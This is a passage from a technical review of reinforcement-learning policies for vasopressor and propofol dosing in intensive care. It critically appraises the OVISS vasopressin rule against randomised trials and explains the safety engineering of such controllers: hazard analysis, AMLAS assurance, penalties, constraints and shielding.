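The learned vasopressor policy with the most evidence behind it recommends only when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock who are already on norepinephrine. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used records from 232 American hospitals and reported lower odds of death when doctors' decisions happened to match the policy's recommendations. The policy does not choose a dose or cover when to stop the drug. It has no connection to a pump, so in practice it could only advise doctors.

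### The rule and its reward

The team derived the rule from data on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and held back another 628 patients from the same hospitals. They then tested it on 10,217 patients from MIMIC-IV, eICU and 18 University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) hospitals, with 6,251 of them coming from UPMC. They divided up to 120 hours of each patient's shock into one-hour steps. At each step, the software takes in 14 measurements, such as lactate and the current norepinephrine dose, and either starts vasopressin or waits.

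The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal written for intensive-care doctors, sets out the reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| MAP below 65 mmHg recovers to 65 or more over the next four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

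The hourly survival point has the odd effect of giving the same score to a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours and one who dies in intensive care after 44. The first collects 24 points, while the second collects 44 and loses 20 for dying. The Bottom Line also objects that the reward counts some benefits twice, because Q-learning already accounts for future rewards and several of these points also depend on the next few hours.

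In the external databases, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. The median norepinephrine dose at the start was 0.20 µg/kg/min under the rule and 0.37 under clinicians. Timing differed little. The rule would have started vasopressin four hours after the onset of shock, compared with five for clinicians, though in MIMIC-IV it would have started an hour later than they did. The main difference is therefore how many patients get vasopressin. Of the 8,884 patients the rule would have treated, at least 5,698 never received the drug.

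Kalimouttou and colleagues evaluated the rule in two ways. One was weighted importance sampling, which reweights the patients whose treatment matched the rule. By this method, the rule's reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). The reward combines survival with laboratory results and drug doses, so the difference cannot be converted into lives saved.

The second analysis compared, hour by hour, what the clinician did with what the rule advised. It gave extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their measured condition, to make the groups more comparable. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). But of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians eventually gave it, only 338 (14%) received it first in the hour the rule recommended.

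### How much confounding would explain it away?

The records did not include the source of each infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Either could affect both treatment and survival. To judge how much such gaps matter, the team calculated an E-value, which is the minimum strength with which an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to produce the whole result by itself.

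The calculation starts by turning the odds ratio into an approximate risk ratio. Between 28% and 43% of patients died in these databases, and when deaths are that common an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in risk. Taking the square root is a standard correction. Inverted so that it is above 1, the risk ratio is

R = √(1 ÷ 0.81) = 1.11

Now suppose a hidden factor is *a* times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of death by *b*. The most it can distort the risk ratio is ab ÷ (a + b − 1). Setting *a* and *b* both to E, and the distortion to R, gives E² ÷ (2E − 1) = R. The solution is

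E = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

At the upper end of the interval, 0.91, R is 1.05 and E is about 1.27. A hidden factor of that strength could make the result statistically non-significant.

Suppose, for illustration, that an undrained infection doubles the risk of death. If 40% of the patients whose care differed from the rule had one, compared with 26% of those whose care matched it, that difference alone would account for the 0.81 (1.40 ÷ 1.26 = 1.11). Figures of 40% and 33% would bring the upper limit to 1. Differences like these could plausibly remain after adjusting for 14 measurements, none of which describes the infection.

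It's less clear whether hidden factors make the rule look better or worse than it is. Doctors tend to give vasopressin to patients who worry them, and the rule would give it to nearly everyone, so patients whose treatment matched the rule may often have been sicker than their records show. That would make the rule look worse. But doctors may also withhold a second vasopressor from a patient whose family has chosen comfort care. That patient counts as a mismatch and usually dies, which makes the rule look better. The E-value measures how strong a bias would have to be to explain away the result, but not the direction of the bias.

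### The falsification tests

The team also looked for associations that shouldn't exist. In one test, they replaced death with a meaningless outcome, whether death fell in an odd or an even time step. Agreement with the rule was not significantly associated with that outcome (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). In the other, they replaced the rule with a crude one that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began. Agreement with that rule was not significantly associated with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30).

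The odd-or-even test is weak. An undrained infection raises a patient's risk of death but doesn't make death more likely in an odd-numbered hour than an even one, so the test would show no problem even if such infections explained the entire 0.81. It can detect some faults in the statistical methods but little else. The two-hour rule is a better test because the same hidden factors could affect agreement with it. Its interval excludes a false benefit as large as the one reported for OVISS. But the two rules disagree about many patients, so the hidden factors may not distort both results equally.

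### Results that depend on the settings

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, UPMC patients | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weights in the reward | Not significant |

The estimated gain in reward was also uncertain in the 628 held-back California patients, at 15 points with an interval from −48 to 129. That interval includes both zero and a gain of 31 points, so the internal validation provides very little evidence for or against a gain.

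There is an innocent explanation for the discount factor. At 0.99 per hour, a death three days ahead keeps about 49% of its weight in training, compared with about 2% at 0.95. A policy trained to ignore deaths beyond the next day or two might well prevent fewer of them. *ABC'S of AI* recommends trying lower values, from 0.5 to 0.7, to isolate short-term effects. But with hourly steps, 0.7 would leave a death 12 hours away with about 1% of its weight, so that analysis could show almost nothing about survival.

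The loss of benefit with two-hour steps is harder to explain. If starting vasopressin at the right stage of shock saves lives, halving the time resolution shouldn't erase the benefit. Longer steps put measurements and treatments in the wrong order more often, as the insulin research showed, and this might explain the result. But one-hour steps have the same problem to a lesser degree, so this explanation also casts some doubt on the main analysis.

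Critics interpret the equal-weights result differently. The Bottom Line assumes that the equal weights apply only to the parts of the reward other than death, and concludes that a small change made the policy fail. *ABC’S of AI* assumes that the change diluted the penalty for death, in which case a weaker link with survival would be expected. It proposes the opposite check, a reward in which the smaller points can never together outweigh a death. That seems the more useful experiment, since nobody would want a policy whose advantage depends on underweighting death.

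The mortality result is clear only for one set of choices among several reasonable ones, and a doctor who follows OVISS would be relying on that set. The results for the other sets do not show that the rule is useless. "Not significant" can mean a smaller effect or just a wider interval, and each change to the discount factor, the steps or the reward produces a different policy.

### Was the comparison fair?

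Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their rule with three simple ones: start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when MAP is still below 65 mmHg more than 12 hours into shock. Following any of these simple rules was associated with higher odds of death. *ABC'S of AI* argues that all three start the drug later than current guidance suggests, and that fairer comparisons would use a lactate above 2 mmol/L, norepinephrine above 0.25 µg/kg/min, or six hours of shock.

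A small Spanish-led study suggests how one of those comparators, a fixed norepinephrine threshold, might perform. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol starts vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.25 µg/kg/min and withholds it below that dose. In-hospital mortality was 30.6% when staff followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was associated with 2.27 times the odds of death (interval 1.08 to 4.85). This is equivalent to an odds ratio of 0.44 for following it, which looks like a much larger benefit than the OVISS figure.

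Yet OVISS and the hospital protocol often conflict. In at least half the patients it would treat, OVISS would start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 or less, when the protocol forbids it. The reported percentages also imply that about 63 of the 98 patients whose treatment followed the protocol never received vasopressin, because they never needed enough norepinephrine to qualify. These patients were probably less ill to begin with, which could explain the protocol's good result if adjustment did not remove the whole difference. If following a simple threshold can be associated with outcomes this good in patient records, a similar association for a learned rule is not strong evidence that the learning helped.

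The Bottom Line points out that the training method did not penalize choosing an action that clinicians had never taken in a similar state. It also asks how many of the largest statistical weights the team capped, since capping adds bias. *ABC'S of AI* doubts that septic shock can be identified reliably in MIMIC-IV and eICU by the study's definition, and lists antibiotics, culture results and other vasopressors among the missing influences on treatment.

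It also calls the benefit larger than trials would suggest, citing a pooled risk ratio of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs. This criticism is overstated because it compares an odds ratio with a risk ratio. Where 40% of patients die, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.88, just inside the pooled interval.

The kidney result deserves more suspicion than it has received because its interval looks too narrow. The odds of starting kidney replacement therapy were less than half as high when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). The paper's counts suggest that roughly 1,500 patients in the external databases started this therapy during shock, which would normally give an interval no narrower than about 0.42 to 0.52. The analysis may have counted some patients more than once or handled the weights in a way that exaggerated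 its precision.

Kalimouttou and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that the mortality result was consistent across the external databases and that the biology is plausible. Patients with septic shock often have too little of their own vasopressin, and the drug may raise filtration pressure in the kidneys and reduce the need for norepinephrine. The researchers accept that early vasopressin could simply be a sign of attentive doctors, that confounding could have hidden the true effect, and that the rule would need randomised trials before bedside use.

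### Randomised trials of vasopressin

The Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST) compared adding low-dose vasopressin with giving more norepinephrine. It was double-blind and ran at 27 centres in Canada, Australia and the United States (Critical Care Reviews). *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports 28-day mortality of 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 778 patients, those percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.85, with an interval of roughly 0.63 to 1.13. The result is therefore compatible with either no benefit or one as large as that in OVISS.

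VASST didn't test early treatment. Patients in the vasopressin group began the study drug an average of 11.9 hours after meeting the entry criteria, as NEJM Clinician reports. Supporters of earlier use point to patients with less severe shock, who needed under 15 µg/min of norepinephrine. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* gives their 90-day mortality as 35.8% with vasopressin and 46.1% without. But the test of whether the effect differed between milder and more severe shock gave a p-value of 0.10, as Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge, so the apparent difference in effect could easily be due to chance.

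In a later trial, VANISH, patients received vasopressin earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* links this earlier use to less kidney replacement therapy. That matches the direction of the OVISS kidney result, though not its precision. VANISH did not reduce overall mortality.

The closest randomised test came after OVISS. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a trial in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two policies. One advised starting vasopressin when the other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other advised waiting until they reached 0.4. Clinicians could depart from either policy. Europa Press'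 *Sepsis* (2026) reports the result from October. Among 3,959 adults, neither 28-day survival nor other measures of recovery differed significantly between the policies. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common with the early policy.

How much this counts against OVISS depends on whether VASSPR could have detected a benefit. Its planners expected 2,050 patients and an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. With nearly twice as many patients, the detectable difference shrinks to about 4 percentage points. The planners also expected that about 30% of patients would never reach the lower threshold, so the policy couldn't affect them. If early vasopressin cut the odds of death by a fifth in everyone else, overall mortality would fall by about 3.5 points. VASSPR had a reasonable but not overwhelming chance of detecting a fall of that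 size, and doctors who ignored the monthly policy would have reduced that chance further.

### Earlier vasopressors with less fluid

The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less intravenous fluid than doctors gave. Two large trials have since tested a fixed strategy in that direction. One of them, CLOVERS, ran at 60 American centres and enrolled patients whose blood pressure stayed low after one to three litres of fluid. It compared restricting fluid and favouring vasopressors for 24 hours with giving more fluid. The restrictive strategy did not significantly reduce deaths.

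ARISE FLUIDS followed in June 2026. According to St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze*, researchers randomised 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to restricted fluid with early vasopressors, or to more fluid with later vasopressors, for six to 24 hours. The main outcome was days alive and out of hospital by day 90. One intensive-care doctor commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal objects that this measure hides a higher death rate in the early-vasopressor group at days 28 and 90, though the difference was not statistically significant. Another notes that 5.0% of patients given more fluid developed fluid in the lungs, compared with 0.6% of those given less.

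These trials offer no support for moving everyone toward the AI Clinician's average recommendation. They changed fluid and vasopressors together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. They also covered the first day of treatment, while the AI Clinician's records ran for up to 72 hours.

### Why a fixed strategy can't settle an individual one

Suppose starting vasopressin early lowers mortality from 40% to 30% in half of patients and raises it from 30% to 40% in the other half. A trial comparing early with late treatment in all patients would find 35% mortality in both arms. The trial therefore can't show whether a policy that chooses the timing for each patient would achieve 30% mortality by always choosing correctly, stay at 35% by choosing at random, or reach 40% by always choosing wrongly.

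OVISS varies its timing in this way. The middle half of its recommended starts falls at norepinephrine doses between 0.08 and 0.45 µg/kg/min. A quarter of patients would start at or below 0.08, sooner than under VASSPR's early policy, and a quarter at or above 0.45, later than under its late one. VASSPR can't confirm or refute that pattern.

It does weaken one explanation for the OVISS result, that more and earlier vasopressin is simply better. If that explanation is wrong, the rule's value has to come from choosing the right moment for each patient, and the evidence for that is weak. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that outcomes were worse when doctors started vasopressin even earlier than the rule advised, and interprets this as evidence of a narrow treatment window. But doctors who start a second vasopressor unusually early are often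 treating a patient who is deteriorating fast, and such patients would do worse whatever the rule advised.

VASSPR's records could provide a better check. For patients on doses between 0.1 and 0.4, whether the hospital's policy was to start vasopressin or wait depended largely on the month. Researchers could run the OVISS rule on those patients and compare outcomes between months when the policy matched the rule and months when it didn't. This would remove much of the confounding, but it would exclude the quarter of patients whom the rule would treat at the lowest doses.

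No prospective test of the OVISS rule appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest study is CASPER, a Cleveland Clinic pilot that was recruiting 300 patients in March 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. It uses decision-support software in the hospital's record system to randomise patients to early or standard vasopressin. The software uses the norepinephrine dose as its criterion, so even a clear result would apply to another fixed threshold, not the OVISS rule.

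## How are safety limits set and defended?

Engineers in fields such as railways and nuclear power have long used hazard analysis to list the ways a dangerous system could hurt someone. They then put a barrier in place against each one and write a safety case, which explains why they think the barriers are enough.

Old patient records can show more about whether a dosing policy avoids particular mistakes than about whether it saves lives. Researchers can use them to count how often a policy recommends a forbidden dose, without guessing how patients would have responded. But the count covers only situations that arose under the clinicians' care, and a different policy would lead patients into others.

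### Tracing a hazard to its causes

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm if nobody controls it. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) analysed an advisory system for fluids and vasopressors. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers looked for hazards in the treatment process using five prompts: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. Under "omission", they identified the hazard of a patient getting no vasopressor. Under "incorrect", they identified three hazards, including a sudden change of dose between consecutive decisions. They set "early" aside because research on early vasopressors was still under way.

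The team then worked backwards from the sudden change to 19 possible causes. Some have nothing to do with the software, such as a kinked line or a syringe filled without the drug. Others include a crude reward, test results from the wrong patient, and a doctor who accepts bad advice because they trust the machine too much. The team drew these as a bow-tie diagram, which puts the causes on one side, the harm on the other, and the barriers in between.

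The team turned causes inside the software into requirements on the model. The main requirement is that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". The team defined a sudden change as a jump of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive steps and checked the requirement on data from 2,160 held-out patients. After seeing the first result, they retrained the policy with a penalty for such jumps and added the latest dose change as an input.

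| Policy | Patients with at least one sudden jump |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original learned policy | 756 (35%) |
| Retrained policy | 170 (8%) |

The analysis found a serious fault that an estimate of survival would not have revealed. But Jia and colleagues conclude that the retrained policy meets the requirement, even though its rate is nearly three times the clinicians'. The requirement does not define "close to" with a number, so it is hard to see what rate would have failed it.

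The threshold also misses some large dose changes. The middle values of the software's five vasopressor levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min, so only a move between the lowest and highest levels counts as sudden. A move from 0.04 to 0.786, a jump of 0.746, does not. A policy could therefore improve its score by recommending a small dose of norepinephrine before the large one.

### From a requirement to evidence

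A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this system controls the risks of vasopressor treatment", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence people can check. The broad claim always applies to a stated use. In the sepsis example, the doctor who makes the final decision is one of the safety barriers in the argument. Connecting the same policy directly to a pump would remove that barrier and require a new safety case.

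Learned software needs special treatment because nobody wrote its rules, so nobody can review them line by line. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a six-stage method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for a norepinephrine policy.

| Stage | What it might produce |
|---|---|
| Scoping | A rule that the whole system must not leave a MAP below 55 untreated, and the policy's share of that job |
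| Safety requirements | A testable version, with the permitted failure rate and exceptions |
| Data management | Records with enough low-pressure episodes and correct event times |
| Model learning | The policy, with a log of design choices such as the reward |
| Verification | Independent tests aimed at difficult cases |
| Deployment | Tests with real monitors, pumps and staff, and a log of errors |

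Much of the judgement goes into turning a system requirement into a model requirement. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must locate pedestrians correctly from 50 metres away, so the box its model draws around a person may be at most 10% larger than necessary. They suggest basing the acceptable level of risk on current practice, existing standards, or the views of people who know the setting. The model's requirement can be less strict if another component guards against the same failure. However, AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so a hazard missing from them could go untested through all six stages.

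The 2021 guidance deals mainly with supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it into AMLAS-RL. The AMLAS-RL requirements cover sequences of actions, because an action that looks harmless alone can be dangerous as part of a series. AMLAS-RL also replaces the fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and the developers don't see the verification plan while they build the system.

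The method was demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time and averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones, so they passed it. The verification team then started the vehicle close to an obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed both requirements. The equivalent test of a vasopressor policy would start with patients whose mean arterial pressure is already down to 50 mmHg.

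The example also shows how a test can be weaker than the requirement it is meant to check. The 20-step limit applies to every mission, but the team checked only the average, so many missions could have exceeded the limit unnoticed. The printed formula for checking whether the vehicle reaches its goal also uses the code for a collision, presumably by mistake. The vehicle has a simulator that reproduces its world perfectly, but nobody has one for sepsis, so a team verifying a dosing policy would have to rely on old records or an imperfect model of patients.

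### Four unsafe scenarios for the AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. The team included Komorowski and Faisal, two of the AI Clinician's creators. Because experts disagree about the best dose in sepsis, the team defined scenarios in which a dose looked plainly wrong. Two of them use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

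| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 ml/hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Fluid above 240 ml/hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

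The team then retrained the policy, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios. They found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was needed to change the policy.

Across 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2%). The original policy recommended 20,079 (2.0%) and the retrained policy 18,929 (1.9%). The clinicians' counts for the individual scenarios add up to exactly 1,000 more than the total in the table, which could reflect overlap between scenarios or an error.

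The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians, but more than half of that improvement was there before retraining. The penalty removed 1,150 unsafe recommendations, about 6% of the original policy's total. The remaining 18,929 are roughly one in eight of the occasions when one of the four mistakes was possible. Festor and colleagues selected patients in the same way as the original study, which had 17,083 admissions. If they had a similar number of admissions, the retrained policy makes more than one unsafe recommendation per admission on average, though a few very ill patients probably account for many of them. These counts come from the training data, so results on new patients could be worse.

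One likely reason so many remained despite a penalty aimed at them is the way the AI Clinician groups patients. If the retrained policy kept the original 750 states, it still gave everyone in a state the same dose. One state might contain a patient with a MAP of 53 and another with a MAP of 62, and if the penalty applies only to the first, averaging across both weakens it.

Festor and colleagues argue that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly, because the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, against 0 for clinicians. These estimates are hard to believe, and they are the weakest part of the study. On the original scale from −100 to +100, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives, and 0 would mean that about half die, but the AI Clinician team had reported a mortality of 22.5%.

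#### Were the clinicians wrong?

Many of the clinicians' decisions that were flagged as unsafe may not have been. About 70% of these flagged decisions fall under scenario A, untreated low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, so doctors may have tolerated a low reading in someone who was otherwise doing fairly well. Some dying patients probably also remained in the data, despite the team's efforts to exclude them. In scenario B, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for instance when arteries in the brain narrow after a bleed.

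The policy had 12% fewer flagged decisions than clinicians, but it may not have made fewer real mistakes. The two would have made the same number if clinicians had a good reason for 12% of their flagged decisions and the policy had none for its own. The study can't settle this because it didn't compare the outcomes of flagged and unflagged decisions. A decision can also be dangerous without matching any of the four scenarios, such as leaving a MAP of 58 untreated for a day.

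Safety rules can rank policies differently from estimates of their value. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on sepsis records from MIMIC-IV. By their rules, clinicians underdosed in 0.35% of decisions and overdosed in 0.19%, while OpenAI's o3 model, used without extra tools, underdosed in 0.72% and overdosed in 1.57%. Yet o3 had the higher estimated value on all three measures the team used, so a developer who looked only at those estimates would have chosen it over the clinicians' policy, even though it overdosed about eight times as often.

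### Penalties, constraints and hard limits

A penalty discourages an unsafe decision without ruling it out. The AI Clinician's scale spans 200 points from death to survival, so a 30-point penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival, ignoring discounting. If the software estimates that a forbidden dose improves survival by 20 percentage points, it will still recommend that dose. That estimate may be wrong, since three lucky survivals among 20 recorded patients are enough to create a 15-percentage-point advantage.

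A constraint sets a budget for harm instead of a price. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the common version, in which training maximises the expected reward subject to

expected total of γʰ × c(s,a) ≤ ξ

Here c is the safety cost of an action, h is the time step, and ξ is the budget. Suppose the budget allows an average of one hour per patient with a MAP below 55, with no discounting. A policy would meet this constraint even if 95 out of 100 patients had no such hours and the other five had 20 hours each, because the limit applies only to the average across patients.

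Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, trained sepsis policies with constraints on low blood oxygen and low urine output. Their full method adds a "guardian" that discourages combinations of patient state and dose that are rare in the records. Together, the constraints and the guardian reduced the predicted number of unsafe states but did not eliminate them.

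The version without the guardian also reduced the predicted number of unsafe states, but its doses almost never matched the clinicians', and its vasopressor dose changes scored about 12 times theirs on the team's measure of smoothness. The policy satisfied its safety constraints mostly where the patient model had little data.

*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* sets its lactate limit at 8.5 mmol/L, partly to avoid restricting the policy too much. Lactate that high indicates a very sick patient, so a policy can stay within the limit while letting someone deteriorate considerably.

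*Safe Score Matching* (2026) replaces the limit on the average with a condition that must hold at every step. In theory, this prevents trading one patient's safety for another's. However, the method learns by trying actions, and it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, neither of which suits intensive care.

Code separate from the learned policy enforces a hard limit by checking each rate the policy proposes before it reaches the pump or the doctor's screen. Researchers call this shielding, which *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines as a mechanism that monitors proposed actions and overrides them where necessary. With a ceiling of 1 µg/kg/min, the code lowers a proposed rate of 1.4 to 1. The check doesn't use any estimate of benefit, so the ceiling applies however large the predicted benefit of a higher dose. Yan and colleagues' claim that real-time correction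 is infeasible in medicine seems too strong for infusions, since the norepinephrine controller tested on beagles already had a ceiling.

A dose limit guarantees that the dose stays within bounds, but not that the patient stays safe. Enforcing a ceiling on norepinephrine requires no model of physiology, whereas keeping mean arterial pressure (MAP) above 55 mmHg requires predicting how the patient will respond. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) states that a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Researchers also have to evaluate the policy with its limits switched on, because the limits change the doses patients receive.

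Hard limits fail when a patient needs an exception. If scenario B were a hard limit, it would stop doctors from maintaining the high blood pressure they want for some patients with a brain bleed. A hard version of scenario A would have forced treatment at 15,630 points where doctors gave almost none, including for some people who were dying. The harm is fairly small in an advisory system because the doctor can order the dose anyway, but a closed-loop controller gives the patient the restricted dose until someone intervenes.

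Designers can make a safety limit less rigid by tying it to a target that the doctor sets, or by letting a doctor lift it for a fixed time. Software can also withhold a recommendation. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery* (2026) describes an advisory method that estimates a patient's response to norepinephrine from a few minutes of readings. It recommends a dose only if it can find a target that keeps the predicted risk of low pressure below a set level. Otherwise it leaves the decision to the clinician. All of these options make the limit depend on a person being available and paying attention.

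### A fallen pressure sensor

Even a hard limit can do harm if it acts on a false reading. An arterial catheter connects through a fluid-filled tube to a transducer, a pressure sensor that staff fix level with the heart. If the transducer drops 20 cm, the reading rises by about 15 mmHg, or about 0.74 mmHg per centimetre, while the patient's pressure stays the same.

Suppose a patient on 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine has a true MAP of 65 mmHg, which is the target, but the monitor reads 15 mmHg too high and shows 80. Under the basic PID formula with the beagle controller's gains, the proportional term immediately cuts the rate by 0.06 µg/kg/min, and the integral term cuts it by about another 0.02 in the first minute. The controller settles when the monitor shows 65, but the true MAP is then 50. The beagle device's safety rule would worsen the underdosing by stopping the drug whenever the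 reading is more than 10 mmHg above target.

An advisory system doesn't fully escape this hazard. The nurse who reviews its recommendation is looking at the same false 80.

A fallen transducer raises the measured peak and trough pressures of every heartbeat by the same amount, almost instantly, with no change in dose. Software that detects this pattern can trigger an arm-cuff reading, which doesn't depend on the transducer's height. If the cuff gives 66 mmHg and the arterial line gives 80 mmHg, the controller should stop acting on either reading until someone has checked. Small errors are harder to catch because a 5 cm slip adds only about 4 mmHg, which looks like normal variation, so staff still need to check the height routinely.

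A rate-of-change limit allows time for that comparison. If the controller can lower norepinephrine by only 0.02 every two minutes, the step in the Augusta nurses' protocol, the rate falls to 0.08 instead of 0.04 while the cuff inflates. But the limit would also slow the response to a real surge in pressure. Designers could allow faster cuts once a second measurement confirms the rise.

The controller then needs a safe fallback. Stopping, which is safest for many machines, could harm a patient who depends on norepinephrine. The drug's half-life, the time the body takes to halve its concentration, is seconds or minutes. Jia and colleagues list acute low blood pressure, stroke, kidney failure and heart attack as possible effects of a sharp drop in dose. A better fallback is to return to 0.10, the rate before the jump, and hold it there, because holding at 0.08 would preserve a cut that the false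 reading caused.

Holding the infusion rate constant is safe only for a short time, because the patient may start bleeding or recover while nothing adjusts the dose. It also doesn't restore drug delivery if the line kinks or the syringe runs out, so staff need a replacement pump and syringe within reach. Propofol needs its own fallback, since a constant rate can let the drug accumulate and stopping the infusion can leave a patient awake on the ventilator.

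The alarm has to bring someone to the bedside before the held rate becomes wrong. A message that reads only "high blood pressure" could prompt a nurse to turn down the norepinephrine, repeating the controller's mistake. A useful message would state that the two readings disagree, the infusion is holding at 0.10, and someone should check the transducer. If nobody responds within a few minutes, the alarm should go to another staff member.

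Engineers can test most of this on a bench before involving patients. They could connect the controller to a simulated circulation, lower the transducer by 5, 10, 20 and 30 cm, and record how far the infusion rate falls before the fallback takes over. If the detector, the rate limit and the fallback are all separate from the learned policy, much of that evidence would remain valid after retraining.

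## What has happened when controllers ran the infusion themselves?

Controllers have run propofol and norepinephrine pumps in hundreds of patients. They usually kept the measured value closer to its target than staff did by hand, but nearly all followed rules that people had designed. The exception is a propofol controller that learned by trial and error on a simulated patient and then anaesthetised 15 healthy volunteers for about an hour each. No policy learned from hospital records appears to have run a sedative or vasopressor pump in a person.

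### How a simulated patient responds to propofol

A simulated patient consists of pharmacokinetic equations, which track where the drug is in the body, and a pharmacodynamic equation, which converts the drug's concentration into an effect, here a BIS reading.

Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, used the same kind of three-compartment model as target-controlled infusion pumps. Let C be the amount of drug in the central compartment, which includes the blood, and let R and S be the amounts in the two compartments that exchange drug with it rapidly and slowly. If u is the infusion rate, then

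dC/dt = u − (k₀ + k₁ + k₃) × C + k₂ × R + k₄ × S

dR/dt = k₁ × C − k₂ × R

dS/dt = k₃ × C − k₄ × S

Each k sets how fast drug leaves a compartment by one route. Metabolism, k₀, is the only route out of the body. The pump can't remove propofol, so a controller that overshoots has to stop the infusion and wait. Meanwhile, drug stored in the other compartments keeps returning to the blood.

The brain also lags behind the blood. Modellers represent this with an effect site, a notional fourth compartment whose concentration E follows the blood concentration B:

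dE/dt = kₑ × (B − E)

Moore and colleagues set kₑ at 0.17 per minute. At that value, if the blood concentration jumps to 3.0 µg/ml and stays there, the effect site reaches 1.5 µg/ml after about four minutes and 2.25 µg/ml after about eight. A controller that raised the infusion rate again after one minute because BIS had barely moved would be responding to this delay, like the nurse who raises norepinephrine every two minutes.

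A curve then turns E into BIS. Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, give a common version with typical values:

BIS = 100 − 100 × Eʰ ÷ (Eʰ + 2.5ʰ), where h = 3.01

At 2.5 µg/ml, BIS is 50. Raising the concentration to 3.5 µg/ml lowers BIS by 23 points, but raising it from 5 to 6 µg/ml lowers BIS by only about 4. The effect of a dose change therefore depends on how deeply sedated the patient already is.

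### What the simulator leaves out

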